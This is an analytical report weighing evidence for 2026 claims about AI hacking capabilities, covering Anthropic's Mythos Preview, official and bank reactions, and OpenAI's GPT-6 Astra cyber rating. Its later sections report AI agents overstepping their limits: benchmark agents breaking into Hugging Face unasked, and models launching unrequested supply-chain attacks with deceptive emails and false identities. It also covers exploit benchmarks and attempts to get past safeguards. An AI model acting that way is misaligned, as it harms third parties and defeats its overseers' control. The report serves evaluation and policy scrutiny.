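Some of the disagreement about Mythos also comes from the difference between the two versions. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that some outside tests used an early version, which was very close to GPT-5.5 at hacking. Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing received the stronger version, which Epoch calls the "April" version. People who reported no great lead over GPT-5.5 and people who reported a large one could both be right, because they were describing different models with the same name. Whether Mythos was "far ahead" of every other model, as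 the leaked draft claimed, therefore depends on the version and the month.

UK AISI noted that its simulations had no active defenders or defensive software and did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. The model also started with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to obtain. Like the unnamed testers in the system card, UK AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, but it could not say for sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

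As in those earlier tests, the model's results were still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process. But testing with a higher limit would not show what happens when a security team notices the attack and cuts off access. The tests confirm Anthropic's claim of a large improvement in attacks with many steps only for networks that nobody is defending.

### Whether other models could find the same flaws

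Some critics argued that Mythos Preview had done nothing special. Ottenheimer called its ability a commodity and pointed to an essay by the security company Aisle, which tested smaller models on flaws from Anthropic's announcement. He credited Aisle with reproducing the FreeBSD finding in all 8 tests.

How much outsiders can conclude from such a score depends on how the test was set up and how often the same model reports flaws in sound code. Finding a flaw in a few suspicious lines of code is much easier than searching an operating system for one. A model that reported a flaw everywhere would also score 8 out of 8.

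David and Gervais, of University College London, ran a more controlled experiment in May. They chose six flaws linked to Mythos that had public fixes, and gave three other models the file containing each flaw (two files in one case). The models could read the code but had no internet access and no hints about the answer. Each model tried each flaw three times, for a total of 54 attempts.

GPT-5.5 found the right flaw in 5 of its 18 attempts, a model listed as Claude Opus 4.7 in 1 of 18, and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, in none. Four of the six successes were on the FreeBSD flaw, which David and Gervais considered the most straightforward. No model found the OpenBSD flaw or the old FFmpeg one. In most failed attempts, the model pointed to a plausible flaw elsewhere in the file.

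The results suggest that Aisle's 8-out-of-8 finding does not extend to the other flaws. On the FreeBSD flaw itself, the three models had nearly 3,000 lines to read and succeeded in 4 of 9 attempts.

David and Gervais did not test Mythos Preview, though, so their experiment can't show that it is better than the others. They also gave the three models far fewer resources than Anthropic gave its own. Their whole experiment cost about $150, while Anthropic spent just under $20,000 running its model about a thousand times on OpenBSD alone. Three attempts can easily miss a flaw that a thousand would find. Anthropic also let its model run the software to check suspected flaws.

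David and Gervais give the technical identifier for "Claude Opus 4.7" as "claude-opus-4-20250514", which appears to be the original Claude Opus 4 from May 2025. If so, Claude's score of 1 in 18 came from a model about a year old and is not evidence about Opus 4.7.

Both tests are also about finding flaws, while Anthropic's main claim was about exploiting them. Carlini and colleagues agreed that older models were good at finding flaws, and wrote that Opus 4.6 had found serious ones almost everywhere they looked. In their view, Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into working attacks was new. Aisle's result could be entirely correct without contradicting that claim.

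### Turning flaws into attacks

Two academic benchmarks provided better evidence on exploitation. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in May. In ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, a model receives a known flaw in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, along with the fix, and has to build an attack. Mythos Preview took full control of that part of the browser for 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did this for any flaw with the same software around it, although one did so for two flaws with private tools.

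Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, which would normally call for caution, but a program scores the attacks automatically, and the benchmark's creators checked the results and records Anthropic gave them. The results are stronger evidence of the model's lead over its rivals than anything in the system card.

The second benchmark, ExploitGym, gives a model two hours to exploit each of 898 known flaws. Mythos Preview succeeded with the intended flaw in 157 cases, and Opus 4.6 in 15. Anthropic's claim of a large jump over its previous model is therefore well supported. The lead over other companies' models was real but uneven, and one other model also produced attacks on the Linux kernel fairly often. ExploitGym's standard test switches off some security protections. Both benchmarks also give the model the flaw in advance, so they don't test whether it can find and exploit one unaided.

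Anthropic's boldest claim was that Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws in "every major operating system and every major web browser". FreeBSD is one confirmed example. Anthropic gave no details of the browser flaws in April because none of them had a fix. Its dashboard covers only open-source software, which leaves out several of the most popular products. The ExploitBench results make the claim believable for Chrome, but outsiders still have to take Anthropic's word that it holds for every major operating system and browser.

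The most serious browser attacks also involved more human help than that sentence suggests. Mythos Preview found the flaws and built the first stage of each attack by itself. Carlini and colleagues then worked with it to make the attacks more severe. In one case, the resulting attack let a web page take over the visitor's operating system. They disclose this help, but only far down in a long and very technical post.

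Perhaps the most important claim for misuse risk is that people without security training can use the model to produce working attacks. Carlini and colleagues wrote that engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training had asked the model for an attack in the evening and found a working one the next morning. They did not say how many engineers tried, how often the model failed or what the targets were. Engineers at an AI company are also better with computers, and with Claude, than most would-be criminals.

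Testing how much Mythos Preview helps beginners carry out cyberattacks would be far easier than the biology trial by Hong and colleagues. Volunteers could attack isolated test machines, half using the model and half using ordinary tools, and researchers would know within days whose attacks had worked. Neither Anthropic nor anyone else appears to have published such an experiment, so the effect remains unmeasured.

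## Claude Mythos: how officials, banks and security experts responded

Banks, regulators and cyber agencies had to respond to Mythos Preview before most outside evidence about it existed. Some reacted to Anthropic's announcement alone, while others waited a week for UK AISI's tests, so their statements differ in how much they add to Anthropic's own claims.

### The fall in security shares

The draft announcement that leaked on 26 March included no test results, but investors sold shares in American cybersecurity companies the next day. By 15:15 GMT CrowdStrike had fallen 5.4%, Palo Alto Networks 5.5%, Zscaler 5.6% and Tenable 8.3%, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *US cybersecurity stocks slide as Anthropic accidentally leaks details*.

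The falls in security companies' share prices are poor evidence that investors expected more cyberattacks, since more attacks would probably increase demand for what these companies sell. Digital Today, a South Korean news site, attributed the falls to a worry that AI companies would take customers from security firms. The investment bank Berenberg expected only incremental advances and pointed out that Claude could already look for flaws in code while programmers wrote it. At most, the falls show that investors took Mythos seriously as a competing product.

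### Reactions to Anthropic's word

On 7 April, the day of the official announcement, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, met the heads of Citigroup, Bank of America, Wells Fargo, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) cited unnamed sources who said the two men wanted the banks to prepare for Mythos and similar models. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reported that Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television but said the bankers were already in town that day. This makes the short notice weaker evidence of alarm than it first seemed.

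Bessent and Powell may have known more than the public did, because Anthropic had discussed the model's hacking abilities with US officials before the announcement. But an official briefed privately by a developer is still relying on that developer. A week later, the Treasury's own technology team was still trying to get access to the model. None of the flaws Anthropic had described was in a bank's systems. The closest was a browser attack that let a malicious website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank.

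Officials abroad then reacted to both the meeting and the model. The Bank of Canada met the country's large lenders on 10 April. At the International Monetary Fund's spring meetings the following week, Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, said that Mythos "could be really bad" in the wrong hands. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said that Anthropic may have found a way to "crack the whole cyber risk world open". They and their colleagues did not know enough to judge how large an advance Mythos was, according to *Mythos AI sparks fear and confusion among global finance elite* (2026), a Bloomberg report published in The Star. One bank executive had been promised a briefing but had not yet received it.

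The US Treasury, Lagarde and Bailey were all relying on Anthropic's claim, so their statements did not independently confirm it. Their concern showed that they thought the claim serious enough to act on, but it added little evidence that the claim was true.

Finance ministers from the G7 group of large industrial economies discussed international oversight of AI on 15 April without agreeing on how to do it. The Financial Stability Board, which normally coordinates work on threats to the financial system, had mostly stayed out of cyber risks. Some of its members don't want to share sensitive information in a group that includes countries like China.

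Two cyber agencies took care to show that they were repeating others' claims. On 9 April, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's electronic intelligence and cyber agency, introduced the model's discoveries with the words "According to Anthropic". In its *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models*, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (2026) wrote that the latest models could "reportedly" cut the time needed to find and exploit a flaw from months to hours, so readers could at least tell that the agency had not measured this itself. It added that it had no indication of misuse so far.

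### Reactions to UK AISI's tests

By 15 April, officials could cite UK AISI's results, including the three complete attacks in ten attempts on an undefended company network, but they described the results differently. Kendall and Jarvis (2026), in *AI cyber threats*, an open letter from two British ministers to business leaders, called Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model UK AISI had assessed. Six days later, Natalie Black of the communications regulator Ofcom cited the same evaluation to operators of essential services in *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* (Black, 2026), but called the model "incrementally more capable" at exploiting flaws.

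Both descriptions are defensible, since the model's puzzle scores continued a trend while its completed network attack was a first. But a company that received both letters would have had trouble deciding how worried to be. It would have learned more from the result and the conditions behind it than from either adverb.

The ministers also wrote that the capabilities of the best models were doubling every four months instead of every eight. At that rate, capabilities would increase eightfold in a year instead of nearly threefold. The ministers did not say what was doubling, so readers couldn't convert the figure into a number of successful attacks or a level of risk.

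Australia provides the clearest example of outside evidence changing a threat assessment. On 30 April, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) updated its advice because "a clearer picture" had emerged of what the models could and could not do. The advice now cited UK AISI's tests and a report from Mozilla that Mythos had identified 271 vulnerabilities fixed in a single Firefox release. Mozilla had stressed that none was a new type of flaw.

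The agency concluded that existing defences still work against AI if organisations set them up properly, because Mythos had often got stuck when it tried to move from office computers to industrial equipment. But it warned that organisations could no longer assume that hostile groups would be many months behind the best models, because researchers had reproduced many of Mythos's techniques with cheap models that anyone can download.

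The agency did not name those researchers, and its evidence for this warning may have been weaker than it sounded. In David and Gervais's experiment, Kimi K2, the only downloadable model, found none of the flaws.

From May onward, officials made stronger claims and stopped citing sources. Three British financial authorities, the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury, stated that current models already exceed "what a skilled practitioner could achieve", at greater speed and lower cost. They did not name a model or a test. UK AISI's tests on undefended networks do not establish such a general claim.

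On 22 June, the Five Eyes cyber agencies (those of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned in *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) that the best models would transform attack and defence within months. The document has no references, and CyberScoop noted in *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* that the agencies did not specifically cite classified sources. They may well have had private evidence, but without knowing what it was, outsiders can't tell whether the agencies had confirmed the developers' claims or were repeating them.

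| Date in 2026 | Who | Evidence cited | Main advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 April | Australian Signals Directorate | Anthropic | Install fixes daily; take systems off the internet where possible |
| 15 April | Kendall and Jarvis | UK AISI | Discuss cyber risk at board level; get certified in basic security |
| 15 April | Cyber Security Agency of Singapore | Unnamed reports | Fix serious flaws on exposed systems; strengthen logins |
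| 21 April | Black | UK AISI | Assess the risk from AI; follow existing security duties |
| 30 April | Australian Signals Directorate | UK AISI, Mozilla, unnamed researchers | The same basics, plus AI tools for defence |
| May | FCA, Bank of England and Treasury | None | Fix flaws faster and in bulk; check suppliers |
| 22 June | Five Eyes cyber security agencies | None | Replace unsupported systems; rehearse for a breach |

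The advice barely changed as the evidence changed, and the British ministers acknowledged that it was the same as for ordinary cyber threats. This helps explain why officials could act on Anthropic's word within two days. Installing fixes promptly and limiting who can log in are worth doing even if Mythos is only half as capable as Anthropic claimed, so officials lost little by believing the company too readily. Paying for access to the best models would have cost more, and iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports that the Australian government told its agencies they did not need that access.

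Financial supervisors mostly responded by criticising weaknesses that banks already had. Australia's banking regulator told firms that their security testing and repairs were not keeping pace with AI, according to Allens' *Board and management briefing preparing for Mythos class threats* (2026). The country's markets regulator then warned in May that the clock was "at a minute to midnight". Murdoch's Reuters report on that warning also mentioned a survey which found that financial authorities lag well behind the firms they supervise in adopting AI and lack data on the harm it causes. Such authorities are poorly placed to check a developer's claims themselves.

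The G7's finance ministers and central bankers also moved slowly towards gathering evidence. In September 2025, the G7 Cyber Expert Group's *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity* (2025) encouraged countries to monitor AI developments. In May 2026, the G7 (2026) reported that, because of recent frontier models, the same group was making "additional efforts" to map the risks and opportunities.

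### Whether the warning was marketing

Anthropic had a great deal to gain if people believed its model was dangerous. The company had announced the day before that its annualised revenue had reached $30 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to an Economist article in Mint (2026). There were also rumours that it would soon go public.

In an AFP report carried by The Standard, David Sacks, an investor who leads President Trump's council of technology advisers, said that Anthropic "has a history of scare tactics". He also said that the world had "no choice" but to take the threat seriously. In the same report, Alex Stamos, a security expert at the startup Corridor, mocked the company's "marketing schtick" and compared its cheerful illustrations to announcing the atomic bomb in a children's cartoon. Stamos still thought that the danger from hackers with AI agents was real.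 Both men objected to how Anthropic talked about the risk more than they denied that it existed.

The Economist gave two reasons for believing Anthropic. The company's claims were serious and specific, such as the one about the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, and large software companies had joined Project Glasswing. One of them was Google, a direct competitor that would have little reason to help Anthropic advertise.

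The specific flaws found with Mythos, such as the 271 that Mozilla fixed, are better evidence for Anthropic's claims than the partners' decision to join Glasswing, because the software's maintainers could examine and fix them. Joining cost the partners little, since Anthropic promised to cover the first $100 million of usage costs. A company responsible for software on billions of devices would want to try a tool like Mythos even if it thought the claims had only a one in five chance of being true.

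The security companies that supported Anthropic's warning know the field well, but they also have products to sell and benefit when customers are frightened. Wendy Whitmore of Palo Alto Networks predicted "some sort of catastrophic attack" in 2026, and Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike, a Glasswing partner, expected a huge influx of new flaws.

Withholding the model from the public was a costly signal only to the extent that it lost Anthropic money. The company planned to charge partners five times as much for Mythos as for Opus once the free use ran out. The $100 million of free use equals about 29 hours of revenue at $30 billion a year. If Anthropic had too little computing power to serve everyone, it might have started with a few rich customers at a high price anyway.

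Hassett's account makes the signal harder to interpret. He said that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". If officials asked for the delay, Anthropic may have agreed in order to please a government it was fighting in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. The request would also suggest that officials found the warning credible, though perhaps only because of what Anthropic had told them. General release would still have brought in more customers, so the likelihood ratio for withholding the model is probably above 1, but only slightly.

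### The GPT-2 precedent

Sacks also wrote that people were wondering whether Anthropic was the AI industry's "boy who cried wolf". He added that the company would have "a serious credibility problem" if the threats from Mythos did not materialise, as quoted by Tangermann in *Top Security Experts Alarmed by Power of Anthropic’s New Hacker AI*.

The obvious earlier false alarm is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI finished in 2019 and at first called too dangerous to release. OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was then OpenAI's research director and insisted that the world needed time to prepare. OpenAI published a small version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. By then two Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had published a replica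 of the full model, so OpenAI's restrictions no longer kept its capabilities from the public.

When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Some misuse may have gone unnoticed because machine-written text is hard to recognise, but nothing like a disaster followed, even after companies released far more powerful models.

This outcome should make people somewhat more sceptical of the next warning. Suppose someone has no idea how often developers' warnings of this kind are justified and considers every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. They would give the next warning a 50% chance of being justified. After seeing one unjustified warning, they would lower that to one in three, by Bayes' rule. If they then found specific evidence that was ten times as likely if the new warning is justified as if it isn't, the odds would rise from 0.5 to 5, a probability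 of 83%. Without the GPT-2 episode, the same evidence would have raised the probability to 91%. The precedent therefore lowers the estimate much less when there is specific evidence to examine than when there is only a warning.

OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 predicted how people would behave if they could produce convincing text cheaply, whereas Anthropic claimed that Mythos had already found specific flaws in programs, which their maintainers fixed. Whether GPT-2 was harmless has no bearing on whether one of those programs, OpenBSD, had a flaw. GPT-2's record is more relevant to predictions about how many criminals would use a model like Mythos and how much damage they would do, because Anthropic, like OpenAI, had little specific evidence for its predictions.

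### How disclosure changes the risk

Another problem with Sacks's test, whether the threats materialise, is that a warning can change what happens next. Anthropic's partners used their early access to repair software, and officials told everyone else to prepare. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* noted in the spring that software makers had the new models while the public and attackers did not.

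Fixing a flaw also reveals it, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program. Singapore's agency warned that attackers with AI can turn a newly published flaw into an attack within hours. On 1 May, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI uncovers flaws that have built up over decades. Installing these updates late could significantly increase the risk of a break-in, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*.

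The case for publishing fixes to software flaws gets stronger as attackers' AI models improve. Suppose 1,000 companies use a program with a hidden flaw, and there is a 5% chance that attackers know about it. On average, 50 companies are exposed. The program's maker then publishes a fix, which reveals the flaw to attackers, and 90% of the companies install it. The other 100 are exposed, twice as many as before. Publishing the fix lowers the average number of exposed companies only if more than 95% install it. But if attackers have capable AI and a 20% chance of finding the flaw on their own, publishing helps if more than 80% install the fix.

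Attackers learn much less from an announcement of a model's abilities if it doesn't describe the flaws the model found. But they still learn that such flaws can be found, and that Anthropic and its partners have a tool worth stealing. The Week's *AI arms race* reported that, within weeks, Anthropic was investigating how a group of users had gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through one of its suppliers.

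Some of the harm that followed the warnings may have come from rushed updates. In its first advice, the Australian Signals Directorate suggested that organisations reconsider how long they test updates before installing them. Later in the year, outages hit Microsoft services, banks and American air traffic control. Many people blamed AI attacks, but according to TechRadar's *We are too busy currently*, the more likely cause was companies and agencies rushing out updates to stay ahead of such attacks.

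### The attacks of autumn 2026

The clearest reports of a rise in AI-driven attacks date from September 2026 onward. Britain had a record number of serious cyber incidents that spring, but hostile states were behind most of them, and officials did not attribute the record to AI. If attacks had stayed at their summer level, Sacks could have claimed that Anthropic had failed his test.

A quiet period would have been weak evidence for that, however, because few attacks would follow either a false alarm or a true warning that people acted on. If a quiet summer had a 90% chance after a false alarm and a 75% chance after a successful warning, someone who had thought the two equally likely should lower their estimate of a successful warning only from 50% to about 45%. Comparing organisations that followed the advice with those that ignored it would be more informative. If attackers broke into many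 that ignored it and few that followed it, the warning probably helped. If attackers left both groups alone, the warning may have been a false alarm, or attackers may not have had the tools yet.

In October, the attacks did increase. Reuters surveyed 16 security, technology and insurance firms, and most reported sharp rises, many between 30% and 100% compared with October 2025 or the rest of 2026. The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) reports increases of 72% at the consultancy Kroll, 60% at LevelBlue and 27% at Booz Allen Hamilton. Cisco's volume was more than double its 2026 average. Sygnia, an Israeli firm, turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had from January to June. One company was willing to pay a ransom, but the gang was apparently so busy that it asked the company to wait.

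Other firms in the same survey saw less of an increase. Rapid7 counted 41% more incidents but no more critical ones, so the critical share fell by almost a third. Sophos and Huntress had about as many cases as a year earlier, although Sophos billed 23% more hours, according to LB.ua's *Компанії з кібербезпеки відмовляють жертвам хакерів через різке зростання ШІ-атак* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the survey.

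The increase is probably real, since so many firms noticed it, but its size is uncertain. Some firms counted incidents and others counted calls for help. A victim that Sygnia turned away would presumably call several competitors, and each would record a new request. Many of the firms also sell help with break-ins, so they benefit from reports of a surge. Outsiders also struggle to establish how much AI contributed to any one attack, as the dispute over GTG-1002 showed.

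The NCSC, which has no such services to sell, provides better evidence on the cause. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) says the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September on 24 November. The NCSC attributed the rise largely to free software that lets AI models run an attack, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. It also found that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new.

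These findings support the forecast that attacks would become faster, cheaper and more numerous. They fit particularly well with the Australian warning about cheap models and the Five Eyes agencies' timetable of months. They do not confirm Anthropic's main claims about Mythos, that it could find unknown flaws and turn them into attacks. Withholding Mythos could not have prevented attacks that relied on freely available tools and familiar weaknesses, but the basic precautions that officials had been recommending since April could have stopped many of them.

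## GPT-6 Astra: from "cannot rule out" to "Critical"

OpenAI's policy, unlike Anthropic's, has thresholds for hacking. In 2026 the company applied both of them, High and Critical, for the first time. In February it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. In August it said nearly the same about Astra and the Critical level. On 1 September it declared Astra Critical, and two days later it began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra.

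### Two routes to each level

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out two ways for a model to reach each level. A model is High if it can automate either whole cyber operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. It is Critical if, with no human help, it can find zero-days of "all severity levels" and turn them into working attacks on many hardened "critical systems" in actual use, or if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

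OpenAI's plain-language summaries make the two levels look closer together than the formal definitions do. In December 2025, OpenAI described High as including models that could develop working zero-day attacks "against well-defended systems". In September 2026, it described Critical as the ability to find unknown flaws and exploit them "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". Someone comparing them would conclude that Critical differs from High mainly in the number of systems and the amount of human help. The September summary also leaves out "all severity levels" and "critical systems", which are probably the hardest parts of the formal definition to demonstrate.

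### High as a precaution

OpenAI expected to need the High label before it had a model to apply it to. Its models' scores on a set of hacking puzzles rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). In December, two months before it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the company announced that it was planning as though every new model could be High.

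OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains the decision of 5 February. OpenAI had set a minimum result for three kinds of test: hacking puzzles, attacks on web applications and attacks on simulated networks. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach all three minimums. OpenAI calls this "necessary but not sufficient" for High, because the puzzles follow a scripted path, flaws in web applications matter less than flaws in operating systems, and the simulated networks lack the defences and monitoring of a hardened target.

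"Cannot rule out" had a fairly definite meaning here. The model did well on tests that OpenAI considered too easy to settle the question, so the company chose the safer label. Readers could also see that the model had only just reached the level where that label applied. It did no better on the puzzles than GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI had not rated High, and it scored 90% on web applications to the older model's 87%. It completed 12 of the 15 network scenarios, compared with the older model's 8, but a scenario counted as completed if the model succeeded once in 16 attempts.

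Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, found little sign of a jump in GPT-5.3-Codex's abilities. The model solved none of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios, and on shorter tasks it clearly beat GPT-5.2-Codex in only one of three categories.

When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the model, he wrote without qualification that it was the first that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity". In its own post, the company wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" the model could fully automate cyberattacks. Fortune (2026) quoted both, but someone who saw only Altman's post would have thought OpenAI had confirmed the capability, when it had applied the rating as a precaution.

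### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking the hacking test ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by METR, a research group that tests AI agents, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Because the target was a real company with its own defences, the break-in is better evidence of what AI can do than a benchmark score. It is also evidence of how the models behave, because nobody had asked them to attack the company.

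OpenAI says Astra took no part in the incident. The incident makes the company's later claims about Astra more plausible, since older models could already do this much, but it doesn't confirm them. OpenAI also believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack, based on tests it ran afterwards.

### What outsiders could tell in August

OpenAI based its 7 August statement about Astra on expert assessments and preliminary tests. Unlike in February, it gave no scores, so outsiders could explain the statement in at least three ways.

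Astra might have done extremely well, or OpenAI's tests might have been too easy to show that any strong model fell short of Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published four weeks later, disclosed that the company had retired its hacking puzzles and web application test because they had become saturated, so the second explanation is plausible. OpenAI might also have been cautious, having just dealt with the break-in at Hugging Face.

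The phrase "cannot rule out" also doesn't show how likely OpenAI thought it was that Astra had reached Critical. A company that uses the phrase whenever the chance is at least 5% would publish the same sentence as one that waits until the chance is 50%. Outsiders had good reason to believe that Astra was better at hacking than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, but they had almost no basis for estimating how much better.

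OpenAI's actions were also ambiguous evidence of how dangerous Astra was. The company stopped internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. This would normally be a credible sign that the model was dangerous, because it delayed OpenAI's own work. But OpenAI had also paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks to make its systems safer after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) cited the incident and Astra's early results together as reasons for stronger safeguards. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell how much of the delay was due to Astra's abilities.

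Some of the trade press reported the uncertainty accurately. IT Brief New Zealand wrote that OpenAI had not yet definitively classified Astra as Critical, and Help Net Security used the word "potential" in its headline, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The most useful part of the announcement for judging the claim was a promise that government agencies and safety organisations would test the model, because independent testers could find out whether Astra was strong or OpenAI's tests were weak.

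### The evidence for Critical

On 1 September, OpenAI said that it had gathered more evidence and now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. It described that evidence briefly in the announcement and more fully in the system card two days later, where some of it looks weaker.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the browser test in which Mythos Preview had taken full control for 21 of 41 flaws. Those flaws were already public, and some may have been in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then used a different one it recalled. OpenAI acknowledges in the card that the score may be inflated. It built a second test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended, and Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also used two flaws that nobody had reported before.

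Two trials on widely used software are closer to the definition of Critical. OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but were not allowed to give it ideas, and it could run up to 64 helper agents at once. In one trial, it broke out of a browser's protections after 29 hours, but the experts then realised they had supplied a version without some of the public version's defences. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the public version. In the other trial, it took full control of an operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

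The 1 September announcement mentioned neither the weaker browser version nor the hours. It also described the operating system attack as combining several flaws, while the card describes an attack that used one. One of the descriptions may be imprecise, but eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* repeated the more impressive claim of several flaws.

Irregular's results are the best outside evidence. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. It also solved 9 of 10 multi-stage scenarios at least once, on a benchmark where GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none seven months earlier. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

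This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's trials. Astra had many hours and dozens of helpers in those trials, and Irregular may use "fully hardened" more strictly than OpenAI uses "hardened". But OpenAI's definition requires success against "many" hardened critical systems, and the company described only two trials. The card's text gives a cut-off for each test OpenAI now uses to look for Critical ability in biology, but none for cyber, so outsiders don't know what results would have kept Astra at High.

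The evidence strongly supports the claims that Astra is a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol and can break into some well-defended software without guidance. Whether this amounts to Critical depends on OpenAI's judgement. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the policy before any of its models reached that level, but it applied essentially the same definition to Astra.

The designation brought extra duties but didn't burden OpenAI very much. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, then began selling the model two days after declaring it Critical. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, also advertised the 100% score on ExploitBench.

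### The tested model and the product

The tests behind the designation measure what Astra can do when its safeguards don't limit it. Most customers receive a model that refuses many hacking requests, and separate programs monitor for misuse and block it. Vetted defenders can apply for Daybreak Blue, which has fewer restrictions. OpenAI planned to start it with a group of testers and then expand access in stages.

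Defenders use working demonstrations of an attack to check whether a flaw is serious. OpenAI reports that when it asked Astra to write one, the model did so 2.4% of the time with ordinary access and 92% of the time with Daybreak Blue. For tasks that involved simulating an attacker, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. An assessor who wants to know what a criminal could do with an ordinary account should start from the lower figures, then ask how easily the criminal could get around the safeguards.

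The evidence on Astra's safeguards is encouraging, but almost all of it comes through OpenAI. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four private companies looked for ways around the safeguards and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. OpenAI's own searches found new tricks that got Astra to help develop attacks, and the company says it added further protections in response. None of these figures would apply to someone who stole the model's weights.

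Journalists often reported the restrictions and the rating together without explaining that they applied to different versions of the model. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that OpenAI was blocking the creation of attacks for now, but also listed the 100% score, which ordinary users could not reproduce. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) put the limited access in its headline but described Astra as a "critical" cybersecurity risk. The security company Socket points out in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the rating is about capability. OpenAI separately claimed that its safeguards had reduced the risk enough for release.

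Thailand's computer emergency team made the same substitution in an official warning. ThaiCERT's *Preparing for Impact* (2026), dated 4 September, calls Critical the highest "risk level" and tells organisations to prepare for changes in AI-driven attacks. Its opening summary leaves out OpenAI's condition that the model needs "the right tools and access", so a reader could easily have thought that anyone with a ChatGPT subscription now had these abilities.

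### Whether Astra stays within its limits

Restrictions on users don't help if the model attacks someone on its own initiative. OpenAI claimed on 1 September that Astra was far more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect explicit restrictions and stay within its authorised scope. UK AISI's study of Astra is mainly relevant to this claim, not to the Critical rating.

UK AISI looked at supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker slips harmful code into software that other people will install. It had seen models try this on real people during its own tests in July. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) attributes 17 unauthorised actions to Mythos and two to GPT-5.6 Sol, including deceptive emails and false identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. UK AISI called the behavior "possible, sustained, and new", though SecurityBrief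 UK reports that the configurations involved were not commercially available.

For Astra, UK AISI moved everything into a simulation in which other language models played the internet. Astra had a difficult hacking task on which earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Nobody asked it to attack anything outside the task. In the results OpenAI included in the system card, Astra made such attacks in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they prohibited internet use. It often asked for permission first but sometimes carried on after receiving only an automated reply.

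On 28 September, UK AISI reported a higher rate than the earlier 12%. With OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, a pre-release version of Astra completed an unrequested attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026). The increase could easily come from differences between the tests rather than from Astra getting worse during September, since one change to the instructions had already cut the earlier rate by a factor of 30.

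In tests by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an independent group that looks for deception by AI models, Astra had seemed much better behaved than its predecessor.

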